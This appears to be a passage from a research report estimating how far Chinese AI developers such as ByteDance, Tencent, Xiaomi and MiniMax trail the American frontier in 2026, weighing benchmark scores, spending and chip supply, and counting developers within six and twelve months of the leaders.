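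Lin had some reason to stress the shortage, since the head of a research team usually wants more chips. But he also had reason to play it down, because he was speaking in front of competitors at an event where, he said, nobody is supposed to be discouraging. The strong Chinese releases later in 2026 don't refute his forecast, which was about who would lead, because a company can follow closely for years without taking the lead. The forecast runs until at least January 2029.

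## ByteDance and its closed models

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be spending more on AI than Alibaba, and its chatbot Doubao is the most popular in China. It does not release the weights of its flagship language models, and there are so few independent tests of them that outsiders cannot say precisely how far they trail the frontier.

### Seed and Doubao

Seed is ByteDance's AI research group. Wu Yonghui, whom ByteDance hired from Google DeepMind in 2025, leads its roughly 1,000 researchers and engineers, according to 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動拚AI代理賽道 擬推出類似Meta Muse的AI助手*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Consumers use Seed's models through Doubao, and businesses through ByteDance's cloud service, Volcano Engine.

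Doubao had over 300 million monthly users in May 2026. In June, ByteDance's models processed 180 trillion tokens a day, and Volcano Engine had 49.5% of China's public-cloud market for AI models, according to *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (纪, 2026). These figures are weak evidence about ByteDance's language models, because more than half of the tokens came from its video and image generators, according to people close to Volcano Engine cited in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* (陈 and 高, 2026).

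ByteDance leads in video. Its Seedance 2.0 ranked in the top two on both the Arena and Artificial Analysis video leaderboards, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Its language models, from the same research group, have done less well.

### Seed 2.0 and Seed 2.1

ByteDance released Seed 2.0 in February 2026. The coding scores below are its own, as The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models* lists them:

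| Benchmark | Seed 2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.5 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 46.9 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 49.7 |
| Multi-SWE-Bench | 45.2 | 47.7 | 52.8 | 50.2 |
| SWE-Lancer | 49.4 | 48.9 | 56.1 | 44.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 55.8 | 62.4 | 60.2 | 56.9 |

Claude Opus 4.5 beat Seed 2.0 Pro on all five tests. ByteDance also conceded that its model did worse than Gemini on obscure facts and gave more made-up answers than its Western competitors. The company claimed top scores on most tests of visual maths and perception, and 35 out of 42 points on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Seed 2.0 Pro cost about a tenth as much per token as Opus 4.5.

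Seed 2.1 followed on 23 June. *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026) reports that ByteDance claimed the highest score on GDPval, a test of professional work, and a place in the leading group on Agents' Last Exam. The second claim is more interesting because Agents' Last Exam had just come out, so developers had had little time to tune their models for it. ByteDance also said that Seed 2.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6, then about four and a half months old, on several coding and agent benchmarks. *ByteDance releases Seed 2.1 Pro and Seed 2.1 Turbo* (Van Weelie, 2026) noted that independent scrutiny was still to come.

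The 钛媒体 commentary *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026) reported that ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro was 21st in a global ranking in August, when Kimi K3 was second and Qwen3.8-Max fourth. It didn't name the ranking, so the position can't be converted into a lag in months. It also quoted ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, as telling staff that the gap between the company's language models and the leading foreign ones had widened. By mid-November, Seed 2.1 was still ByteDance's latest major language model.

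### Why ByteDance fell behind

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, stepped down as chief executive in 2021 but now spends much of his time on AI. According to unnamed sources cited by 陈 and 高, he said at a Seed meeting in late July that he could accept trailing the industry for a while. He also opposed distillation, because copying what Claude can already do would bring ByteDance closer to Anthropic but never past it.

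If ByteDance really does train without distilled answers, its case is relevant to the dispute about Moonshot, because ByteDance fell behind Moonshot despite having far more money. But ByteDance also turned to coding late, so the comparison can't show how much distillation matters. 陈 and 高 write that the big Chinese internet companies noticed only in early 2026 that they had missed the start of the coding market, by which time Zhipu and Moonshot were clearly ahead in it.

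Zhang blames a shortage of training data. According to Bloomberg's sources, he told staff in the autumn that Seed's pre-training dataset was several orders of magnitude smaller than those of the leading American developers. Taken literally, this is hard to believe. Even if Seed had only the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used for Kimi K2, a dataset two orders of magnitude (100 times) larger would have 1,550 trillion, about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the world's whole stock of good public text. 第一财经's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026), citing other unnamed sources, gives a much more plausible version in which Seed's dataset is simply smaller.

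At the same meeting, Zhang said that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not catch up with them before 2029 or 2030. His estimate, like Lin Junyang's forecast, is about catching up with leaders that keep improving, so it doesn't mean that Seed is three years behind.

ByteDance is responding with a much larger model. In early August, 陈 and 高 reported discussions about a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, and a person close to Seed compared it to a gamble. Days later, the Financial Times reported that a model with up to 10 trillion parameters was already in pre-training, a stage that typically takes three to six months. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report (*ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*).

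ByteDance could probably afford to train such a model. If it used the same share of its parameters per token as Kimi K3, about 3.7%, and trained on the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, pre-training would take

$$6\times370\times10^{9}\times33\times10^{12}\approx7.3\times10^{25}$$

operations. That is over seven times the figure for V4 Pro and about a seventh of the estimate for Grok 4. Twenty thousand Nvidia H200 chips, which calculate about as fast as the H100, could do it in roughly three and a half months.

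### Spending and chips

ByteDance is a private company. Nearly all the figures for its spending come from unnamed people, and the figures differ widely. Tech Digest's *TikTok parent company targets $23 billion AI spend* (2026) put the initial plan for 2026 at 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), about half of it for chips. On 9 May, Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) reported an increase to at least 200 billion yuan (roughly $30 billion).

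Bloomberg's sources gave a much higher figure that month. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*, whose headline is in Singapore dollars, reports that ByteDance spent about US$25 billion in 2025 and was discussing up to $70 billion for 2026 and, if business went well, roughly $100 billion for 2027. The sources called these numbers preliminary. In November, City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant* said the $70 billion would be spent over three years. That would average $23 billion a year, less than ByteDance reportedly spent in 2025, so the three-year period is probably a mistake.

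ByteDance's net profit fell to $20 billion in the first half of 2026 as its AI spending rose, according to three people familiar with its finances cited in TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). This supports the claim that spending increased greatly but doesn't show by how much. Even spending of $30 billion would match Alibaba's current pace. At $70 billion, ByteDance would spend more than twice as much as Alibaba, but only about two-fifths of the $181 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on average. Data centres are much cheaper to build in China, so the difference in capacity may be smaller than the difference in spending.

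The reports on chips are just as tentative:

- **Nvidia.** ByteDance planned to buy about $14 billion worth in 2026, according to Ferra.ru's *ByteDance потратит около 14 млрд долларов на ИИ-ускорители Nvidia за год* (2026). That is more than the whole chip budget in Tech Digest's account. It also planned a trial order of 20,000 H200s after Washington allowed limited sales.
- **Other suppliers.** Feng's sources say that a growing share of the budget goes to Chinese chips, and analysts told Liu (2026), in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance’s AI billions?*, that the smaller chipmaker Iluvatar CoreX was best placed to benefit. Bloomberg also reported a deal for millions of chips from the American company Qualcomm.
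- **Its own designs.** A unit of about 1,000 people has designed a processor comparable to Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market. ByteDance is also working with Qualcomm on a general-purpose processor for early 2027, according to Chen (2026), in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, again from unnamed sources.

The H20 does only about 15% as many calculations per second as an H100, so ByteDance would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100.

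ByteDance also leases data centres abroad, where it can legally use chips it can't import into China. The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* lists a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland. The draft US rules of 16 November on renting chips threaten part of this capacity.

Much of all this hardware does not train language models. It also selects videos for TikTok and Douyin, its Chinese counterpart, and answers Doubao's users. ByteDance doesn't disclose how many parameters its models use per token, but suppose the average is 10 billion. At two operations per parameter, 180 trillion tokens a day take

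$$2\times10\times10^{9}\times180\times10^{12}=3.6\times10^{24}$$

operations. Three days of that would exceed the pre-training of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The true figure could be far lower, since models can reuse stored results for repeated input, but the comparison shows how a rich company can still run short of chips for research. 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, a commentary from 19 November, says that ByteDance no longer has enough compute to pursue many research projects in parallel. In August Seed merged overlapping teams to concentrate on a few.

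### Why closed models are harder to test

DeepSeek had published V4 Pro's weights, so CAISI knew exactly which model it was testing, and anyone can repeat the test on the same model. Testers of Seed 2.1 have to send questions to ByteDance's servers and trust that the model behind them stays the same. One version, Seed 2.1 Evolving, changes every week, according to DoNews' *字节跳动上线豆包Seed 2.1系列大模型* (2026), so its scores are soon out of date.

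Sending questions to the developer also weakens a held-out benchmark. ByteDance could store the questions and train on them later, whereas CAISI could run PortBench on V4 Pro without DeepSeek seeing the tasks. Without the weights, outsiders also can't remove a model's safeguards to test its full capabilities.

American closed models pose the same problems, but UK AISI and CAISI tested some of them with the safeguards turned off, which requires the developer's cooperation. No such arrangement with ByteDance seems to be public. Seed set up a safety team in October and said it would seek independent validation from academic and other institutions, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*.

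Limited availability abroad is a further obstacle. ByteDance launched Seed 2.0 through Doubao and Volcano Engine, with a project page only in Chinese, and it released Seedance 2.0 first in China. But the reseller AI/ML API offers Seed 2.0 Pro abroad as Dola Seed 2.0 Pro.

Secrecy alone doesn't explain the lack of scores, though. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max is closed too, and it came ninth in Arena's front-end coding ranking for 23–29 November.

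### Which evaluations include ByteDance

Jiang, Lu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong tested 37 Chinese and American models released up to September 2025. They found that OpenAI's GPT models clearly led in reasoning about images and text together and Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) was competitive. Seed 2.0 ranked sixth for text and third for vision on Arena early in 2026, according to Digital Applied, a marketing blog and so a weak source. Stanford University's AI Index uses a ByteDance model to compare the two countries.

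Other evidence on ByteDance's models is sparse. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), which lists the leading Chinese models in Arena's late-November rankings, names none from ByteDance for text or front-end coding. Seed 2.1 may have ranked too low, or Arena may not have included it. Artificial Analysis has a page for an older coding model, *Doubao Seed Code*, but its results fields are blank. CAISI has published evaluations of DeepSeek and Moonshot models, but apparently none of a ByteDance model.

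ByteDance was almost certainly within twelve months of the frontier in early 2026, since a model ranked sixth on Arena is very unlikely to have been worse than the best model of a year earlier. It probably still was in December, if Seed 2.1 is at least as good as Seed 2.0 and performs anywhere near as well as ByteDance claims. But the evidence is much weaker than for DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot or Alibaba, and most of it concerns a model from February.

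### What open-weight counts leave out

Several popular measures of Chinese progress can't include ByteDance's best models because the company hasn't published their weights. Raschka measures lag from the day a developer publishes a model's weights, and Hugging Face counts downloads and derivatives. ByteDance publishes some research models, such as November's Cola2, which adapts video-generation methods to text, but anyone who judged ByteDance by these releases would badly underestimate it.

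Measures that follow only the best Chinese model have a similar blind spot. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the two countries at 3% in the autumn, but Mint shows that the figure was based on one DeepSeek model's score on one benchmark, LiveBench.

Omitting ByteDance has probably had little effect so far on estimates of the lag, because Moonshot and Alibaba appear to be ahead of it in language models. The omission matters more for counting developers. Someone who used open-weight rankings to decide whom to warn about a dangerous training method would miss a company with about 1,000 AI researchers and perhaps the largest AI budget in China. If the model with up to 10 trillion parameters succeeds, the rankings could also omit the strongest Chinese model of 2027.

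## Tencent, the newer entrants and the total count

Like ByteDance, Tencent can pay for AI research out of its other businesses, in its case the messaging app WeChat and video games. Its language models are called Hunyuan in China and Hy abroad. In December 2025 it hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI and made him chief AI scientist. Eleven months later its newest model tied for first among Chinese models in an independent test.

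### Tencent after Yao Shunyu

Yao had worked at OpenAI on Operator and Deep Research, two products in which a model carries out tasks on the web by itself. Before that he proposed ReAct, a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning and using tools. He runs both the Hunyuan models and the computing infrastructure behind them at Tencent. He explained why he joined in a June 2026 conversation with a Tencent executive, which appears in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026). He thinks pre-training and post-training now work on almost any problem, so the hard part is finding good problems, and Tencent's many products supply them.

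Tencent rebuilt its training infrastructure in February 2026 and says it has since released a major version every two months on average, according to Exame's *Tencent lança novo modelo e diz superar Z.ai e Moonshot* (2026). A preview of Hy3 came out in April with 295 billion parameters and used 21 billion per token. The preview of Hy4, released on 28 August, had 770 billion and used 49 billion. Pre-training Hy4 would therefore take about 2.3 times as much computation as Hy3 on the same amount of text. The Hy4 preview is a 1.56-terabyte download, up from 598 gigabytes for Hy3 (Willison, *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, 2026). The finished Hy4 followed on 4 November and can also read images and operate a computer. Tencent (2026) promised to publish the model's weights within days.

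It is hard to say how much of this is due to Yao, because a bigger budget would have helped any research head. Tencent's capital expenditure rose 176% in a year to 52.8 billion yuan ($7.9 billion), according to The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. The yuan figure is apparently for a single quarter, which would make it slightly more than Alibaba spent in the three months to September.

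Yao's move is also weak evidence of a general return of Chinese researchers. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research finding that 87 of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. According to Qian, salaries at Chinese developers are roughly an eighth of those at American ones.

Tencent's own tests of Hy4 are favourable but inconclusive. Tencent had 163 experts judge the August preview on 203 engineering tasks without knowing which model had done the work. The News International's *Tencent's Hy4 AI model beats rivals in coding tests* (2026) reports average scores of 2.99 out of 4 for Hy4, 2.94 for Kimi K3 and 2.92 for GLM-5.3. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, each average would have a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than Hy4's lead over Kimi K3. The finished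 Hy4 beat GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's updated V4.1-Flash on every test Tencent published, but its results against Kimi K3.1 Pro were mixed. Tencent concedes that Hy4 trails the best closed models in research-level maths, long programming jobs and difficult questions about images.

Human voters rated Hy4 less highly. In Arena's front-end coding ranking for 16–22 November, IT之家 lists it 26th with 1,650 points, while Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came ninth with 1,751. On Arena's scale, that 101-point gap means voters would prefer Qwen4-Max's work about 64% of the time.

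In January 2026, a month after he joined Tencent, Yao said China could realistically catch up with the United States in three to five years, according to The Decoder. That would be between 2029 and 2031, close to the date Zhang Yiming later gave for ByteDance. But Yao also said the main technical hurdle was China's lack of advanced chipmaking machines. It isn't clear whether he expected China to have them by then, and without them the estimate may not mean much. Hy4 is weak evidence for his forecast, because it shows Tencent catching up with Moonshot, which is also behind the United States.

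### Xiaomi and Meituan

Xiaomi, best known for its phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025. By March 2026, its MiMo-V2-Pro was one point below Zhipu's GLM-5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Running the index on Xiaomi's model cost $348, compared with $2,304 for GPT-5.2 and $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6. In April, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi K2.6 tied for the highest score among open-weight models at 54, six points behind GPT-5.5, according to *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Within twelve months of the first release, according to Gul, MiMo models accounted for nearly a fifth of all the text that OpenRouter's customers processed.

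A newcomer in 2025 didn't have to invent much, because DeepSeek and Moonshot had published their models' weights and detailed accounts of how they trained them. Xiaomi probably moved so fast mainly because it could build on this work and had the money to do so, though that doesn't explain why other rich companies did worse.

In September Xiaomi claimed the top score among open-weight models for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Any lead it had was gone by October, when Artificial Analysis ranked GLM-5.3 and the updated DeepSeek V4.1-Flash joint first among open-weight models on version 5 of its Intelligence Index. In November MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 34.57 on the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE, below Xiaomi's own Flash version at 36.40, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). The SuperCLUE score may well understate what the Pro model can do, because a flagship that scored below its own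 light version may have struggled with the test conditions, such as a time limit.

Meituan, a food-delivery company, is an even less obvious AI developer. It already had an established team by January 2026, when *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) described a LongCat reasoning model and credited at least 80 contributors. Gul dates Meituan's entry later, to its release of LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, and says the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter by the end of that month.

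Gul also writes that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. If so, Meituan has done what DeepSeek had not yet shown it could do on Huawei's chips. Meituan does not seem to have published a technical report on LongCat 2.0 that would confirm this. Confirmation would require details of which chips Meituan used, how many, and whether it used them for pre-training as well as the later stages. A similar claim about Zhipu's GLM-5 turned out to be ambiguous on that last point, so the LongCat claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

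### MiniMax, StepFun, Baidu and Huawei

MiniMax, from Shanghai, also offers voice chat and image generation. Its M2 model was the best open-weight model on the Intelligence Index when it came out, although it uses only 10 billion of its 230 billion parameters per token, according to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) reports that M2.5, released in February 2026, was the same size and scored 42 on the index, level with DeepSeek's V3.2 but 8 points behind GLM-5. M2.5 also made up more answers than its predecessor. In November, the newer M3 and M3.1-Flash scored about 42 on SuperCLUE, which uses a different scale from the Intelligence Index.

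StepFun's latest model in that test, Step-5-Preview, also scored about 42. StepFun entered the field before Xiaomi. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) already charted StepFun's Step 2 model.

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, makes the Ernie models. Ernie is not among the Chinese models that IT之家 highlights from Arena's overall and front-end rankings in mid-November, or among those that HK01 names from SuperCLUE. Baidu's lag can't be estimated reliably without a current independent score.

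The same is true of Huawei and its Pangu models. Huawei matters much more to the other developers as a chipmaker than as a competitor.

### The developers on one index

Version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which would otherwise be the obvious basis for a count, is too new to use. Raschka (2026), in *aa intelligence index*, updated a gallery of 110 models on 2 November and found version 5 totals for only 15 of them.

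SuperCLUE covers more Chinese developers. Its November edition tests models in Chinese on agentic coding, mathematical reasoning, handling very long texts, following instructions exactly and avoiding made-up answers. HK01 names models from eleven Chinese developers, including Meituan and the speech-technology company iFlytek, but gives no scores for those two. 凤凰网's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第一，中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026) adds the results for Qwen4-Max and Hy4 from an update on 18 November.

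The scores in the table below are SuperCLUE's as of that date. Converting a gap in points to months requires scores for older American models on the same scale, so the last two columns also use results from other independent tests.

| Developer | Best model tested | Score | Points behind Gemini 4 Argon (73.62) | Within six months | Within twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 61.61 | 12.0 | Yes | Yes |
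| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.46 | 12.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 61.01 | 12.6 | Probably | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash-1017 | 58.95 | 14.7 | Probably | Yes |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | 50.66 | 23.0 | Probably | Yes |
| ByteDance | Seed 2.1 Pro | 42.06 | 31.6 | Unclear | Probably |
| MiniMax | M3 / M3.1-Flash | about 42 | about 32 | Unclear | Possibly |
| StepFun | Step-5-Preview | about 42 | about 32 | Unclear | Possibly |
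| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 36.40 | 37.2 | Unclear | Probably |

SuperCLUE reasonably treats models less than a point apart as tied. The published coding scores are all consistent with a test of just 26 tasks (Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69%, which is 15 out of 26), so if the five parts count equally, solving one more coding task raises a model's total by about 0.8 points.

Slow models also lose many points on this test. Alibaba's September model, Qwen3.8-Max, ran out of time on 69% of the coding tasks, while Qwen4-Max finished all of them. Qwen4-Max scored 18 points higher overall, partly because it is faster. Slowness may also explain the low scores of ByteDance, MiniMax, StepFun and Xiaomi.

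Gemini 4 Argon is also an imperfect stand-in for the frontier. It led SuperCLUE but scored 8 points below Claude Opus 5.5 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, so the best American models may be further ahead than the table suggests.

### Five within six months, seven to nine within twelve

On 18 November, a model was within six months of the frontier if it was better than GPT-5.5, the leading American model on Artificial Analysis' index in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed this test easily, because it had matched an American model from September. GLM-5.3 passed by about 3 points. GLM-5.2 had been 4 points behind GPT-5.5 in June, and GLM-5.3 scored 7 points higher than GLM-5.2.

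DeepSeek's updated V4.1-Flash tied with GLM-5.3 in October, and Alibaba's September model scored 2 points higher than both. Tencent (2026) says that Hy4 ranked second among Chinese models on the same index, which would put it above GLM-5.3. That makes five developers within six months.

Two of the five are less certain to belong in the count. On version 5, which relies more on private questions, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's model trailed the leader by 26 points and scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. In September, Epoch AI had also put DeepSeek's V4 Pro slightly more than six months behind. If private tests are the better guide, both developers could drop out of the count, leaving three.

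To be within twelve months, a model had to match Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released exactly a year earlier. Xiaomi probably qualifies. Its April model tied with Kimi K2.6, which Epoch AI scored 2 points below Gemini 3 Pro, and Xiaomi has since released a new generation. ByteDance probably qualifies too, based mainly on Seed 2.0's high rank on Arena early in the year. These two bring the count to seven.

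Including MiniMax and StepFun would bring the total to nine. They scored about as well as ByteDance on SuperCLUE and better than Xiaomi, but no recent result shows how far their models are behind American ones. Tencent's case shows how much an old score can understate a developer's ability. Its Hy3, released in July, scored 41 against 35 for GPT-5 in Artificial Analysis' *Hy3 vs. GPT-5 (high)*. Hy3 was therefore less than eleven months behind the United States at release, but that result alone would not show that Tencent was within twelve months in November.

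### Counting by who trains a base model

Another way to count is to include only companies that have pre-trained a large model from scratch, which gives six. Moonshot (2.8 trillion parameters), Alibaba (2.4 trillion), DeepSeek (1.6 trillion), Tencent (770 billion) and Zhipu (744 billion) clearly have. ByteDance is the sixth, since it pre-trains its own models, though it doesn't disclose their size.

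Beyond these six, the total depends on what counts as large. MiniMax's M2.5 has 229 billion parameters but uses so few of them per token that pre-training it would take about a tenth as much computation as pre-training Kimi K3 on the same text. Xiaomi, StepFun, Meituan, Baidu and Huawei also develop their own model families. If they all pre-train at a comparable scale, the total is twelve.

This count can be higher than the count by capability because training a large model doesn't guarantee a good one. ByteDance has more money than Moonshot and probably a worse language model. In principle the count could also be lower, because a company could get near the frontier without training a base model. It could download another developer's weights and do only the post-training, which Zhipu showed can add a great deal.

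The two counts are useful for different warnings. A warning about a dangerous pre-training method has to reach six to twelve Chinese companies, while one about a post-training method has to reach everyone who has the weights of a strong model and enough chips to train it further, a group nobody has a list of.

### Are there dozens?

Gul claims that dozens of Chinese companies are producing competitive models, but the article names only about fifteen. Two of them, SenseTime and Baichuan, don't appear in the November results. The article's best example of Chinese strength, ByteDance's Seedance, generates video. If "competitive" means having a good product in some branch of AI, such as video or speech, there may be dozens of such companies. Seven to nine have general-purpose language models within a year of the frontier.

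The count is similar in Arena's rankings. In mid-November, only six Chinese developers had a model in the top 30 of either the overall or the front-end ranking: Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi. None had a model in the overall top 20, but this exaggerates the gap because American companies filled many of those places with several versions of the same model. Kimi K3 came 22nd, 39 points behind the leader, which means voters would prefer its answer to the leader's about 44% of the time.

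Larger totals are usually counts of something other than developers. Bloomberg Intelligence says the Chinese market has over 1,100 language models, according to Mint, but one company can release many, as Alibaba did with the eight sizes of Qwen3. On LiveBench, the benchmark behind Bloomberg's estimate of the gap, only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese.

### Will the number shrink?

Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, says Chinese AI may stay unprofitable until 2030 and argues that the industry needs more consolidation and steadier prices. ByteDance's Doubao earns money, but DeepSeek's and Tencent's chatbots are free.

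Prices for businesses are falling too. On 17 November Tencent released Hy4 flash, a smaller model that costs $0.28 per million output tokens, and halved that price on its cloud service until the end of the month. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $10 for the same number of tokens, about 36 times Hy4 flash's full price. If K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, it uses about nine times as many parameters per token as Hy4 flash, so computation explains only part of the price difference. Kimi is the better model, and its developer can charge more for difficult work, but Tencent can afford to charge very little for simple work for a long time.

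The companies near the frontier, however, are unusually well protected from losses. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi can subsidise their models from other businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot and Zhipu depend on investors, who have funded both generously. Zhipu and MiniMax together raised over $1 billion when they listed in Hong Kong in January, and MiniMax's shares doubled on the first day. A price war is therefore more likely to remove smaller developers, many of which are not in the count.

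Some developers have already fallen behind. In mid-2025 Artificial Analysis still included Baichuan and 01.AI in its chart of Chinese AI progress, but neither is among the developers HK01 names from SuperCLUE in November 2026. Baichuan still makes models, according to Gul.

A merger could also reduce the count by one, for example if Alibaba bought Moonshot, in which it already holds a stake. Moonshot's researchers and methods would still exist, but Alibaba might stop publishing the weights of Moonshot's best models, as it has with most of its own.

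The rising cost of base models is probably a bigger threat to the count than bankruptcy. Zhipu and ByteDance are planning models with trillions of parameters each, which shows how large the next step is. A company that can't afford that step can drop out of the count without closing. If it is five months behind today and releases nothing better, it will be more than twelve months behind in a little over seven months.

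New companies can quickly replace existing ones. Xiaomi needed about a year to get from its first MiMo model to a tie for the best open-weight model in the world. As long as the leading Chinese developers publish their weights and methods, another rich company could do the same, though it would have to pay for a much larger base model than Xiaomi did.

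## How far behind Chinese developers are

Estimates of the Chinese lag in 2026 range from two to ten months. Almost all would still place the leading Chinese developers near the frontier, but they leave very different amounts of time to warn anyone. The estimates differ mainly because people compared different models on different tests and used different rules to convert scores into months.

CAISI estimated in April that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier, and it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, covers only hacking, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses an index from Epoch AI. Tveit Ihle's *How far behind are open models* (2026) compares results on public and private tests.

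| Source | Date | Models compared | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American model each day | General (ECI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed model each day | General (ECI) | 4 months and 8 points on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | General | 8 months |
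| Tveit Ihle | First half of 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | General and hacking | About 6 months in general, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and closed models | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking (Cyber ECI) | 6–7 months |
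| Raschka | November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 | Artificial Analysis' long-run index | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| Artificial Analysis, via Tom's Hardware | Late November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Intelligence Index, version 5 | 65 points against 47 |

CAISI's July figures are the ages of the American models it judged similar to GLM-5.2. It judged GPT-5.2 similar overall and Claude Opus 4.6 similar at hacking.

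Several of the rows track open-weight models rather than Chinese models. This used to make little difference. When Tveit Ihle repeated his analysis with only Chinese open-weight models, the results were nearly the same going back to July 2024. But the open-weight rows leave out Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max and all of ByteDance's main models.

### How Epoch AI turns scores into months

Epoch AI calculates China's lag behind the United States for each day. It takes the highest ECI score of any Chinese model available that day, then finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher. The lag is the time between those two days. Scores within one point of each other count as equal.

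The estimated lag is very sensitive to small differences in score. In mid-December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had one of the best Chinese scores, 145.3. OpenAI's o3 was more than a point ahead, at 146.8, so the lag was measured from o3's release eight months earlier. With half a point more, Qwen3-Max would have counted as level with o3, and the lag would have been five months, measured from the July release of Grok 4, the next better American model. Half a point is small compared with Epoch AI's 90% interval for Qwen3-Max, which was over 13 points wide.

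The seven-month average also includes the maximum lag of 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model first passed it in May 2024. The average is therefore a fair summary of 2023 to 2025 but a poor guide to 2026.

For its 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI uses a more lenient rule:

1. It draws benchmark results at random from its full set, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new set of the same size.
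2. It recalculates every model's ECI from the new set, and repeats both steps many times.
3. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the repetitions.

So a model can lose in 95% of the repetitions and still count as level.

This rule explains most of a discrepancy in Epoch AI's figures. The average gap is 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year, but the average lag is only four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. The two extra months equal about 2.3 points at the same yearly rate, so the lenient rule in effect ignores a gap of that size.

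The remaining month probably comes from the frontier rising in jumps. In the same data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). If the frontier had risen in a straight line between those two models, it would have passed Kimi's score in late September. Even under the strict rule, the lag starts only when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, about eight weeks later.

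Under the lenient rule, the gap is roughly four months, the age of the newest closed model that testers can't clearly distinguish from the best open-weight one. Under the other rule, it is six months, which is how long ago closed models first reached the open-weight model's actual level. Six months is the better estimate of how long ago the leaders first met a problem that the followers are about to meet, because the lenient rule counts every unclear comparison in the followers' favor.

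Epoch AI's earlier comparison of open-weight and closed models found a lag of only three months for January 2023 to October 2025, while its estimate of China's lag averaged seven months over the same period. The tie rules may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models of 2023 and early 2024. Tveit Ihle also finds a notably longer lag for that period when he counts only Chinese models.

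The average lag is also longer than the lag measured on the day of a release, because a follower falls another day behind every day until it releases something better. Suppose Chinese developers always matched the leaders after 64 days, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but did so only once every three months. The lag would then rise from 64 days to about 155 before the next release, and average about 110 days, or three and a half months. Raschka's figure of two months and Epoch AI's of four are therefore closer than they look.

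### Public and private tests

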